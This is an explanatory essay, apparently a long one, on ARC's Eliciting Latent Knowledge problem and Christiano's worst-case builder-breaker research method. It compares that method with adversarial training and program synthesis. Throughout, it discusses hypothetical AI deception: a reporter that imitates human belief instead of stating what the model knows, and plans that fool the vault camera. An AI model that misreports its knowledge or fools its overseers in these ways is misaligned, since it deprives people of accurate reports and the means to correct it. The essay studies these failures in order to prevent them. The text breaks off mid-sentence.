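Christiano wants to avoid *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they grow. He thinks it should be possible to avoid it however those facts turn out, so he looks for a training algorithm that is competitive with ordinary training and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. The ELK game applies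 the same test to a narrower failure, in which a reporter gives a clearly wrong answer even though the model has latent knowledge of the right one.

### Why the harder problem might be easier

A strategy that works in every plausible case is harder to find than one that works in practice, and Christiano admits that none may exist. He still expects the search to be easier in some ways.

It is quicker to think of one way an algorithm can fail than to describe how it usually behaves. Write $C$ for the set of plausible cases, and let $F(s,c)$ be 1 if strategy $s$ fails in case $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The breaker rejects $s$ by showing that

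$$\exists\,c\in C:\ F(s,c)=1.$$

Someone who wants to know how often $s$ fails has to estimate

$$\sum_{c\in C}p(c)\,F(s,c),$$

which requires the probability $p(c)$ of each case and the behaviour of $s$ in all the likely ones. The breaker needs a single $c$ and no probabilities. Christiano and colleagues say that they can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

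A commenter under Christiano's post objected that this helps only with rejecting strategies. To accept one, someone has to show that $F(s,c)=0$ for every plausible case, which seems to require the understanding of the strategy's behaviour that the method was meant to avoid. Christiano replied that researchers can work fast until they have an algorithm that is hard to break, and that they are a long way from having one. He left open how close such an algorithm would be to one that works.

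The standard also makes toy cases valid tests. A strategy that has to work in every plausible case has to work in the simple and extreme ones, where people can see exactly what the model is doing. This is why ARC could use the Game of Life as a counterexample to the complexity penalty, even though that example would be nearly worthless as an experiment on how real networks behave. A comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes the related point that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption anyone can make about the world, after the assumption that the problem never comes up.

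Christiano's last reason is that nobody knows what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive. An algorithm designed with a very wide range of failures in mind is more likely to work whatever happens. The 2021 report warns that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may break down soon after they become able to, and there may be little time to develop another. Researchers may also be unable to study the failure beforehand, because the models they have are too weak to show it. Christiano and colleagues say this possibility is much of what makes misalignment frightening to them.

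These arguments support two separate conclusions. The fear of a sudden breakdown is a reason to want a strategy that works in the worst case. Paper tests are fast and toy cases are simple, which suggests that looking for such a strategy is an efficient way to do research, even if AI advances slowly and with plenty of warning. Buck Shlegeris warns in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst.

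Shlegeris also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that alignment researchers need a "security mindset". In computer security, the worst case matters because an attacker may look for it. Only part of this carries over to ELK. The SmartVault's search for good-looking plans may well select plans that fool the camera, but nothing selects for a predictor whose internal structure happens to defeat a regulariser. ARC therefore needs its other reasons for counting such a predictor as a counterexample.

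### A substitute for proof and experiment

Many machine learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because it seems to have no good feedback loop, and a theorist could be wrong for years without finding out. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern. They write that robust progress is very difficult "without having some methodology similar to experimental verification or proof", but they think the game's feedback is strong enough to serve this purpose.

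The feedback depends on being able to fill in the details of strategies and counterexamples. ARC usually leaves both vague, as a mathematician might leave a proof informal because they expect they could formalise it. If someone tries to make a counterexample precise and can't, ARC takes this as a sign that it has relied too much on intuition.

Christiano's post gives an example of this. *Imitative generalisation* is a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data well. In Christiano's failure story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its training data directly off the simulated computer. Facts about how atoms make up people and cameras would then make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. People could use the resulting model to predict the footage perfectly, but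 not to find out whether someone has hacked the camera.

When Christiano looked at the story more closely, he found it inconsistent. A computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes that same computer, so the AI would have to model some parts of the world more roughly. But its rough concepts could still be lower-level than people's, or just alien to them, and then the facts connecting the two would again be missing. The counterexample survived in this different form, so trying to make it precise had shown that the argument didn't need the false assumption that the AI models the whole world as atoms.

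Theoretical computer scientists work in a similar way, though on better-defined problems. They often begin designing an algorithm with a vague hard case. Christiano's example is a graph (a set of points joined by lines) with two dense clusters and only two lines between them. Suppose someone proposes to check whether a graph is in one piece by looking at 100 of its lines chosen at random. If each cluster has 100 points and every pair of points within a cluster is joined, there are 9,900 lines inside the clusters and 2 between them. The sample will miss both connecting lines about 98% of the time. The theorist can then go back to improve the algorithm without asking how common such graphs are.

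Early cryptography is a closer comparison because its researchers didn't begin with agreed definitions. Christiano describes their method as telling a story about how someone could learn something about a secret. Suppose an army sends either "attack" or "wait" every morning, and its code always turns the same word into the same string of symbols. An eavesdropper who can't break the code can still notice that today's string matches yesterday's, and infer today's order from what the army did yesterday. The army can fix this by mixing fresh random numbers into each message, and the eavesdropper then has to find another way in. Stories like this gradually led cryptographers to define *semantic security*, which requires that seeing an encrypted message not help an eavesdropper feasibly work out anything about the original apart from its length. Cryptographers could then prove that a code met this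 definition, given certain assumptions.

Christiano says that notions such as "cheating" in interactive proofs went through the same informal stage, but he grants two differences. First, most parts of theoretical computer science leave that stage quickly, while alignment research has stayed in it. He attributes this partly to academics' tendency to pick tractable problems and partly to how few people take his approach to alignment. Second, a theorist can list every point and line of a graph, but nobody can completely specify a story about the world, and this difference may be permanent. Christiano therefore concedes that a traditional theorist has better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case, though he thinks that in practice this is usually a difference of degree.

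ELK so far resembles cryptography before semantic security was defined. The breaker can show that a proposal fails, but no definition yet lets the builder prove that one works.

### Two ways to finish

Christiano and colleagues would count either of two results as a success. The first is a strategy that nobody can break, which would be ready for testing in practice. The second, which Christiano calls a second "victory condition" in his post, is a simple test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. He hopes such a case would show the basic difficulty, for example by revealing an assumption about real networks that every working method has to make.

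Neither an unbroken strategy nor a hard case is a training objective. An unbroken strategy would probably include a loss function, but the builder would have written that function before the strategy was tested in the game. A hard case describes a situation, and researchers would learn from it only which losses to stop trying.

Even a strategy with no known counterexample would need to be tested in practice. Christiano expects, at best, some convincing arguments and several years in which people look for a plausible failure and don't find one, rather than a literal proof of safety. Someone would then have to implement the algorithm, which he describes as the last step in making it precise. Experiments might reveal unanticipated failures. They would also be needed to measure things that theory can't settle, such as whether honest training takes 1.01 or 101 times the resources of ordinary training.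 He thinks this practical work would probably take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory.

That order applies to a particular algorithm, not to the whole field. Christiano wanted theoretical and applied research to proceed in parallel, partly because he saw a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work mattered.

Wei Dai asked in the comments what else Christiano would do before letting such an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. Christiano listed proofs of key properties where possible, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if an important assumption were false. He would also test the system on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and change the training procedure in the worst ways that the safety argument still permits. That last step is an experimental version of the breaker's role.

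### Imagined networks and real ones

Christiano agrees that real networks are unlikely to be as tidy as the ones in ARC's stories, which do things like simulate physics or draw logical conclusions from a list of axioms. But he expects powerful models to do some things that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and he doubts that a technique that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning. A bigger and messier model is more likely to contain *some* part that is easy to understand, but it is less likely that *every* part will be. If a technique works only on simple reasoning, Christiano would deal with the simple kind first and then move on to the complicated kind.

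This argument works well for guarantees but less well for practice. Christiano writes that he hasn't seen an alignment scheme that needs complexity to work. The complexity penalty may be a partial exception, since it might keep working for longer in a messy network than in a tidy one.

The commenter who objected about acceptance also had the opposite worry about toy models, that solutions would work on them but fail on real systems. Christiano answered this more modestly, saying he suspected that an algorithm that handled all the toy cases would have "the right basic shape".

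### What counts as plausible

The method needs some limit on the stories a breaker may tell, and Christiano doesn't define one. Another commenter pointed out that his standard therefore depends on how strictly plausibility is judged. A strict test comes close to asking whether failure is the most likely outcome, while a loose one comes close to asking whether failure is logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that no firm line was needed, because he expected the most plausible remaining failure to become less plausible as a strategy improves, until it is obviously not worth worrying about.

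Rohin Shah, who liked the method in general, asked how Christiano could tell when a story was compelling enough to go back and look for a new algorithm. Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Shah then offered a story that seems to fit any algorithm at all:

1. The designers fail to consider some circumstance.
2. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider and fails in this one.
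3. The circumstance occurs, and the model does something unsafe.

If a story about some unspecified rule leading to disaster were a valid counterexample, the breaker would win every round and nobody would learn anything. Christiano said he would start from such a story but then ask what the rule is and why it leads to disaster. He adds detail wherever the story looks doubtful, until he either finds a contradiction or becomes fairly convinced that the remaining details could be filled in. He can't specify a billion parameters, so he has to stop somewhere, and he agreed that this takes discretion. Shah answered that he couldn't reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop, though he meant this as a comment on his own abilities more than on the method. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* likewise finds that both Christiano's post and the ELK report describe the research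 loop at a high level but leave out detail about its steps.

ELK leaves less to discretion than the general method. Shah's story wouldn't win a round of the ELK game, because it doesn't describe a particular bad reporter or show that the model knew the right answer. Two people could still disagree, but they would be disagreeing about a specific question, such as whether a compressor could simulate a human efficiently enough.

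Shah also asked about a method that had taken longer to judge. *Iterated amplification* trains AI assistants on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check each piece. One early objection involved people translating between two languages when they know only one of them. A model could learn the other language from a huge amount of text, but there might be no way to divide that learning into pieces that people could check. Christiano remembered discussing the example in about 2016. Until mid-2017, he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions.

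The delay was partly due to his move to applied work, but he also said that in 2016 it was less clear to him what an algorithm had to do to be safe. A failure story may be quick to find, but it isn't decisive until people agree on what counts as failure. The ELK report made progress on this by defining a bad answer narrowly.

Christiano may also loosen the standard if every algorithm looks doomed, by adding an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible and discarding any story that violates it. A commenter asked whether the assumption could be that a certain failure, though possible in theory, is very unlikely. The ELK report's rules wouldn't allow this, because a test case counts however unlikely it is. The worst-case standard still holds if an assumption excludes only impossible cases, but excluding rare ones replaces it with a judgement about probability.

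### When the breaker misses something

Wei Dai also questioned the comparison with cryptography, which had made Dai *more* pessimistic about alignment. A security proof covers only the attacks in its mathematical model. For example, a proof might treat encryption as an abstract calculation, while a real attacker measures how long the computer takes to run it. If cryptographers with precise definitions still miss real attacks, alignment researchers who rely on informal stories could miss a great deal.

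Christiano replied that theorists usually find it easy to describe attacks that a proof doesn't rule out, and that real systems go wrong mostly because people don't care enough about security to address them. He suggested testing this on SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to other computers. After skimming a paper that analysed its security, he guessed that experts already knew of an important gap between the paper's model and real implementations. He hadn't checked, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

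Dai's objection doesn't affect the ELK report's rejections, but it weakens any future acceptance. How reassuring it is that nobody can think of a failure depends on who has tried and, if Christiano is right about SSH, on whether anyone acts on what they find.

### Whether the task is possible

When Christiano describes his method, many people tell him his task is impossible, since any algorithm will surely be misaligned under *some* conditions. He calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns.

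He says his reasons for hope are mostly intuitions. The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. Modern machine learning rests on simple algorithms that look good on paper and also work at scale, so perhaps alignment can too. In theoretical computer science and mathematics, he finds that people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. There are exceptions, such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Even there, researchers have learned a good deal about why a proof is so hard to find.

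Christiano also thinks that egregious misalignment is an unusual sort of failure. If opening a compressed file causes a computer to record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, better code should have been able to prevent that, whatever the facts about compression. He doesn't feel the same way about bridges, and would wonder why it should be possible to design one that stands up even in the worst case. Some commenters thought he had put misalignment in the wrong category. One wrote that misalignment seemed entirely natural, and another that nobody could yet sketch a design that avoided it.

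Ofer, another commenter, gave an argument against any competitive scheme that uses helper models to align a stronger one. If every model capable enough to help is also too capable for people to check without another helper, then the first useful helper might be misaligned, and nobody could find out in time. Ofer compared this with evolution, which doesn't seem to have produced any creature between the first mammal and humans that was both useful enough and simple enough. This is close to the kind of hard case that Christiano would count as a result. But Ofer assumes that no suitable helper exists and doesn't explain why, which is what Christiano hopes to learn from a hard case.

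The authors have a more definite reason for optimism about ELK. They can describe what an honest reporter would do in the Bayes net case, and they see no reason why a reporter would have to lie just because the predictor reasons with a Bayes net.

In his post, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible way to fail. In the ELK report, he gave a 50% chance of finding a worst-case solution and a 25% chance that, within a year, major progress would qualitatively change the picture. The report notes that its authors had different views, but together they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

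The 50% estimate had no deadline, so the fact that ELK is still unsolved almost five years later doesn't refute it. The 25% estimate was for major progress within a year, and whether that happened depends on what counts as major. The prize contest fell within that year, but nobody won its top prize. There is no agreed hard case either. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues is a step towards one, but it leaves out most of ARC's regularisers. ARC later tried another approach, turning catastrophe into a quantity that training could reduce.

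## Why the game's verdicts cannot be minimised

ARC did write losses down, and the breaker had an argument against each. That leaves the third reading of the claim, that nobody can turn the game's verdicts into a number for gradient descent to reduce. This is true of the game as ARC plays it, but the game is only part of the explanation. Even if researchers gave up the worst-case standard, the answers they can check still wouldn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

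### What a verdict depends on

In the notation used earlier, where $F(s,c)$ is 1 if strategy $s$ fails in the plausible case $c$, the builder wins if

$$\exists s\ \ \forall c\in C:\ F(s,c)=0.$$

The baseline's loss $L(\theta)$, by contrast, is an average over training data. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes with the reporter's parameters $\theta$, and $\theta$ doesn't appear in the builder's winning condition. It is hidden inside $F$. Write $\Theta(s,c)$ for all the reporters that strategy $s$ could plausibly produce in case $c$. Let $B(\theta,c)$ be 1 if the reporter with parameters $\theta$ gives a clearly wrong answer in that case although the model knows better, and 0 otherwise. Then

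$$F(s,c)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta(s,c)}B(\theta,c).$$

The breaker does the maximising by naming a bad reporter, which leaves no $\theta$ to adjust. The human simulator counts against the baseline whether or not a particular training run would find it, and two runs that start from different random parameters get the same verdict even if they end with different reporters. The verdict applies to the whole strategy $s$, which already includes the loss and the gradient descent that minimises it.

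A verdict often applies to many strategies rather than one. Christiano and colleagues usually start from a broad idea, such as labelling only the cases people are confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy built on it at once. The builder fills in details only if the breaker has trouble.

$F$ can only be 0 or 1, so a small change to a strategy usually leaves $F$ unchanged, and there is no slope to follow. This is a minor obstacle. An image classifier is also either right or wrong about each picture, so engineers train it on a smooth substitute, such as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. But they can calculate this substitute only because they have the correct label.

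A bigger obstacle is that the breaker describes cases instead of sampling them. Each term of $L$ needs an actual $z_i$, a list of numbers that some predictor has computed. A case in the game is a story in which the breaker fills in only the details that bear on the strategy. Christiano and colleagues point out, for example, that it doesn't matter who is president in the story. People can reason about a predictor with a trillion times as many variables as the human's net, but they can't feed that description to a reporter and compare its answer with a label.

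People also decide which stories count, and they may change their minds. In one round, the breaker claimed that gradient descent might learn things that people couldn't learn by doing science on the same budget. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that a builder could overturn this by arguing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. For now the counterexample stands, because the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover a fact in a particular way, and it isn't clear how the builder would expose a contradiction. A better argument could reverse the verdict with no change to the strategy or the data, whereas a loss on fixed data changes only when $\theta$ does.

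ARC could still get a number by training a model to imitate its judgements of strategies, as the SmartVault's owners do with their judgements of footage. It could then search for strategies that the model rates highly. But the rating would measure whether a strategy looks unbreakable to ARC, so a hard enough search might find strategies whose flaws people overlook, just as the vault's search might find plans that only look good on camera. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. It treats "conceptual alignment research" as a separate task that such work could help with later. Judging strategies on paper falls under conceptual research.

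Developers cannot skip $F$ and minimise $B$ instead, even though $B$ depends on $\theta$, because they would need to know the correct answers. In a story, the breaker stipulates that the diamond is gone, so "Yes" is wrong. In a real training run, the developers would need the same fact about the real vault, which is what they built the reporter to tell them. Christiano and colleagues write that they would be in better shape with "a ground truth label instead of just the human's judgment". Such labels, which developers lack in the cases that matter, would reward the direct translator where the human simulator goes wrong.

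The 2021 report considers one human judgement that would apply to a reporter directly. Suppose aliens who run our universe as a simulation gave us the program, enough computing power to run it, and the software that turns it into video. We might need only a few years to work out which parts of the simulation are people and diamonds, even if finding the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone hit on it. If people could recognise it quickly, they might be able to use that judgement to define a loss for training a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the correspondence for any Bayes net, and they can't. Until someone can, a search for convincing correspondences might return a human simulator.

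### Worst-case standards that do give an objective

An objective can be written for the worst case. Researchers in other fields train neural networks against worst cases and have written programs that find counterexamples and learn from them.

#### Small changes to an image

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a problem with two nested parts:

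$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is a change to the image. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes an attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts $\theta$ so that even this change does little harm.

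The inner part is easy to solve for a very simple classifier, such as one that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "seven" if the total is positive. For a picture of a seven, the worst allowed change lowers the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With two pixels, weights of 3 and −2, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total drops by 0.5, so a picture with a total of 0.4 falls to −0.1 and gets the wrong label.

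Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change step by step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

At each step, the program raises or lowers each pixel by $\alpha$, whichever would increase the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back within the allowed range of changes. After several steps, the network trains on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one.

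This search might miss the worst change. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it ended at very similar losses almost every time. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients would do much better, though they can't exclude an isolated change that raises the loss far more. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks in 2017 classified handwritten digits correctly more than 89% of the time, and small photographs 46% of the time.

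Researchers had to specify the attacks on an image classifier before they could train against them. Once they had fixed the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, nobody needed to argue about whether a particular change was plausible. They also kept the correct label, because a seven with slightly altered pixels is still a seven.

#### Rare groups

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst of several possible data distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a version that divides the training data into groups $g$ and minimises the loss of the worst one:

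$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

In one of their tests, Sagawa and colleagues had a network tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network that classifies by the background alone can therefore do well on average, but it will do badly on those 56 images, so its worst-group loss will be high.

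Sagawa and colleagues also had to decide what counts as plausible. They note that preparing for a very wide range of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, which guard against implausible distributions. They avoid this by using their prior knowledge of misleading patterns to list the groups in advance. Every training image comes with both a label and a group.

#### Programs that learn from counterexamples

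*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* is a way of writing programs automatically, and it resembles ARC's game more closely. The aim is to find a program $P$ that meets a specification $\sigma$ on every input:

$$\exists P\ \ \forall x:\ \sigma(P,x).$$

*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the loop:

1. A synthesiser finds a program that meets the specification on a small set of inputs.
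2. A verifier looks for any possible input on which the program fails.
3. If there is none, the search is over.
4. Otherwise, the failing input joins the small set and the synthesiser tries again.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) uses the same loop to find functions that prove a system is stable. In a small example, $g$ must be positive everywhere except at zero. The learner first proposes $g(x)=x$, and the verifier refutes it with $x=-1$, because $g(-1)=-1$. The learner then requires $g(-1)$ to be positive and proposes $g(x)=x^2$, for which the verifier finds no counterexample.

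This loop doesn't use gradients. The verifier accepts a candidate or returns a counterexample, and that is enough to drive an automatic search, so neither the yes-or-no verdict nor the need for one candidate that works in every case stops ARC. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes that the loop must end if candidates and inputs consist of finitely many true-or-false variables. According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), the verifier doesn't always need to be able to certify success and may, like the breaker, only be able to produce counterexamples.

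But a computer has to be able to run the verifier. *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (2022) defines one as a function that takes a candidate and returns either "true" or a state in which the candidate breaks one of three written conditions. A general-purpose logic solver can search for such a state. An ELK verifier would have to take a training strategy and return a plausible world in which the strategy fails, and nobody has written down which worlds are plausible or exactly what counts as failure.

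According to *Sciduction* (2012), this kind of loop is hard to use when there is no precise specification, when there is no precise model of the environment, or when verification is too resource-intensive to repeat. The loop works best when checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. ELK has neither a formal definition of knowledge to serve as the specification nor a list of plausible worlds to serve as the environment.

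People can take part in such a loop without turning every possible failure into code. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), people used a software tool to look for failures in a language generation task, and the examples they found were used in training. Each failure still had to be a concrete example that somebody could recognise. A perfectly faked video doesn't qualify, because a person watching it will say the diamond is safe.

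| | What the search adjusts | Possible failures | Who or what finds them | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A network's parameters | Small changes to an image | Repeated gradient steps | The image's label |
| Worst-group training | A network's parameters | Groups listed in advance | Comparison of the groups' losses | The image's label |
| Program synthesis | A program | Inputs from a defined set | A logic solver | A written specification |
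| The ELK game | A training strategy | Any plausible world | A person | The breaker's stipulation |

The first three rows have a defined set to search and a verdict that a computer can work out. The game lacks both because of how ARC chose to play it. ARC wants to catch failures that nobody has thought of yet, so it can't list the possible worlds in advance.

### The tie that remains without the game

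Suppose ARC drops the game and asks only for a reporter that works in typical cases. The direct translator $R_T$ and the human simulator $R_H$ still agree on every question in $D$, the set of questions people can answer correctly. So $J(R_T)=J(R_H)$ for any loss $J$ that depends only on a reporter's answers on $D$, whether $J$ is an average, a maximum, or the loss on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues found a tie of this kind in their experiments. A network that fits every training image has zero loss both on average and on the worst group, so worst-group training cannot reduce its loss any further. With the usual settings, both kinds of training reached at least 99% accuracy on every group in the training data, but accuracy on new images from the worst group was often poor. This changed when the researchers greatly strengthened the penalty on parameter size, so that the networks could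 no longer fit every training image. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images for the bird photographs and for a task of judging celebrities' hair colour.

| | Average loss, usual penalty | Worst-group loss, usual penalty | Average loss, strong penalty | Worst-group loss, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |

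On the bird task, much of the gap between 21.3% and 84.6% arose because the strong penalty harmed ordinary training. The worst-group network improved by only about 8 points. On the hair colour task, the worst-group objective made no difference until the penalty was strong, and then it more than doubled the accuracy. On a third task, which involved sentences, a strong penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did.

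The tie in ELK is harder to break. The 56 waterbirds on land are a rare group, but they are in the training data with correct labels. Once the penalty stops a network from fitting every example, those labels can lead it to rely on the bird instead of the background. The corresponding group in ELK is undetectable tampering, for which nobody can provide a correctly labelled example. A penalty can still separate the two reporters, but only by their structure, and ARC had a counterexample to each penalty it tried.

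Adversarial training would make things worse if it searched beyond $D$ for difficult cases. If the inner search found the perfectly faked footage, a person would have to label it, and the mistaken label would favour the human simulator. The better the search is at finding footage that fools people, the more reliably training would favour the wrong reporter.

The missing loss therefore has two causes, and one can imagine removing either of them alone. Suppose the training data had correct labels even for tampering that no person could notice. The direct translator would then get a lower ordinary average loss than the human simulator. The game's verdicts would still be judgements about strategies, which nobody could minimise, but this would hardly matter because the developers could minimise the average loss instead. The breaker might still find a different bad reporter, such as one that predicts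 how the labels came about.

Suppose instead that researchers keep the same labels but stop playing the game. The tie remains, and checkable answers still can't break it, which is why ARC turned to regularisers. The worst-case standard matters at this stage because it rules out a penalty that would usually, but not always, break the tie correctly. Researchers with a lower standard might accept that penalty, but they would still have to devise it.

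The game's verdicts aren't a loss because of how the game works. Labelled answers alone don't supply one either, but that is due to the problem itself, and a better definition could help with it. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in relation to *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They say that people who choose between two readings of a network rely on consistency checks and on judgements about its structure, and that if anyone could define these completely, the definition could serve as a loss function.

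### Test worlds written as code

Although a verdict is not itself a loss, it can help someone find one. For example, the breaker defeated the complexity penalty by making the direct translator need a great many parameters. Christiano and colleagues noticed that those parameters carry information about the predictor, because they record how human concepts appear inside it. This led to the penalty on reporters that work with too many predictors. They say that even the failed penalties make the bad reporter's job harder and reduce the range of situations in which training would prefer it.

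Rejected losses may also have practical uses. If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would train several reporters with different data and different combinations of regularisers, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter mentioned tampering. They think that a reporter which does well in training and fails later is most likely answering as a person would, so a warning from even one reporter deserves attention. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for giving alarming answers or for differing from one another.

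A more ambitious reply is that developers could turn counterexamples into programs and score strategies automatically. ARC's Game of Life example partly does this. Its predictor assigns probabilities to entire histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with what it has observed, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The simulated humans see only the total number of live cells in each block of the grid. They explain these totals with five kinds of object, ranging from a still four-cell one to a 13-cell one that travels in a straight line, and call anything else "active" or "stable". For example, they would predict that a certain five-cell object at position (4, 10) will be at (5, 11) four steps later.

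Both reporters are short programs that estimate the probability that a given object is at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the object's pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to block totals, works out what the humans would conclude from them, and averages the results.

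The direct translator and the human simulator can give different answers. Suppose the predictor assigns 90% probability to histories in which a five-cell object has broken up but five other live cells keep the block's total unchanged, and 10% to histories in which the object survives. The direct translator outputs a 10% chance that the object is there. The totals are the same in every history, so if they would make the humans 95% sure that the object is there, the human simulator outputs 95%.

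In a coded world, unlike the real vault, a program has a complete record of what happened. It could therefore test a strategy without asking anyone for a verdict:

1. The program runs the world and stores the state of every cell.
2. It gives the strategy only what real developers would have: a predictor, the block totals, and the simulated humans' answers to easy questions.
3. The strategy trains a reporter on these.
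4. The program asks the reporter about cases in which the humans are wrong and the predictor has good evidence of the truth.
5. It compares the answers with its record.

For a list of worlds $w_1,\dots,w_K$, let $\theta_k(s)$ be the reporter that strategy $s$ produces in world $w_k$, and let $\hat B$ be the share of these hard questions that it gets clearly wrong. The strategy's score is

$$A(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat B\big(\theta_k(s),w_k\big),$$

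or the largest of the $K$ terms, for a developer who cares about the worst world on the list. This supplies both things the game lacks, a defined set and a verdict that a computer can work out. A developer could use the score to choose the strength of a penalty or to compare two penalties, and could even have a program search for new ones.

The third reading needs a qualification because developers could minimise failure over a finite list of coded worlds, though nobody can minimise it over all plausible ones. They could use this objective to choose a strategy, but not as a loss for training the SmartVault's reporter, because no program has a record of where the real diamond is. The reporter would still train on whatever loss the chosen strategy contained.

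If a strategy scores badly in a coded world that people agree is plausible, the failure is a counterexample with very little room for dispute. It also shows that training did find a bad reporter, whereas a counterexample on paper usually shows only that training could find one. A strategy that passed in one run might not be safe even in the same world, since training from another random start might find the human simulator.

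A good score would mean less, partly because the worlds would have to be small. The predictor in ARC's sketch goes through every possible history, and in the Game of Life each starting pattern produces exactly one history. A block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ starting patterns, so a working version would need either a far smaller grid or a predictor that approximates. But ARC's argument against the complexity penalty depends on objects made of many cells. In a small world, the direct translator may be the simpler reporter, and the penalty would pass. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the preference reversed at 45,000 variables, so the complexity penalty would get a perfect score on a list of worlds with no more than 10,000 variables each.

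Size affects the time penalty in the same way. The direct translator compares a pattern cell by cell, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the objects. ARC assumes that the time needed for human inference grows more slowly, because people who deal with bigger objects would make coarser observations. A test on small objects could miss the size at which the human simulator becomes faster.

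The simulated human is another weak point because it understands the world only through a short table of objects and their patterns of behaviour. A strategy might succeed only because that table is so simple. ARC's programs are also unfinished. The functions that supply the predictor's and the humans' initial beliefs, and the one that looks up an object's pattern, contain only descriptions of what they should return. The function for human inference starts from the predictor's beliefs, apparently by mistake.

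Finally, a thorough search for high-scoring strategies may find one that exploits something the $K$ worlds happen to share. In program synthesis, the verifier addresses this problem by supplying a new input whenever a candidate fails. Developers could likewise add a new world each time someone found one where the current best strategy failed. The computer would then do much of the builder's work, but people would still have to think of the next world. ARC's contest followed the same pattern on paper.

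If developers instead drew the test worlds at random from a larger collection, they could use the score to estimate how often the strategy works across that collection. They would first have to decide which worlds to include and how likely each one is.

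## What an average-case relaxation averages over

A developer who finds ARC's worst-case standard too strict could settle for a strategy that usually works. "Usually" might refer to any of four things:

- inputs: the reporter may answer some questions wrongly, as long as it does so rarely
- predictors: the strategy may fail for some of the networks that training could produce, as long as it works for most of them
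- training runs: for a given predictor, some runs may end with a human simulator, as long as most end with a direct translator
- reporters: any one reporter may miss tampering, as long as several of them together seldom do

Each of these could make an existing loss acceptable. None of them supplies a loss that separates the direct translator from the human simulator.

### One world in twenty

Suppose there are twenty equally likely worlds, and a developer wants to add the complexity penalty to the reporter's loss. In nineteen of the worlds, the predictor's net has 10,000 variables, so by the earlier made-up figures the direct translator has a complexity of 150 units and the human simulator has 500. In the last world, the net has 100,000 variables and the direct translator has a complexity of 1,050. If training always finds the reporter with the lowest loss, the developer gets the direct translator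 in nineteen worlds and the human simulator in the twentieth.

ARC would reject this strategy because of the twentieth world. A developer who tolerates a 5% risk would accept it, because

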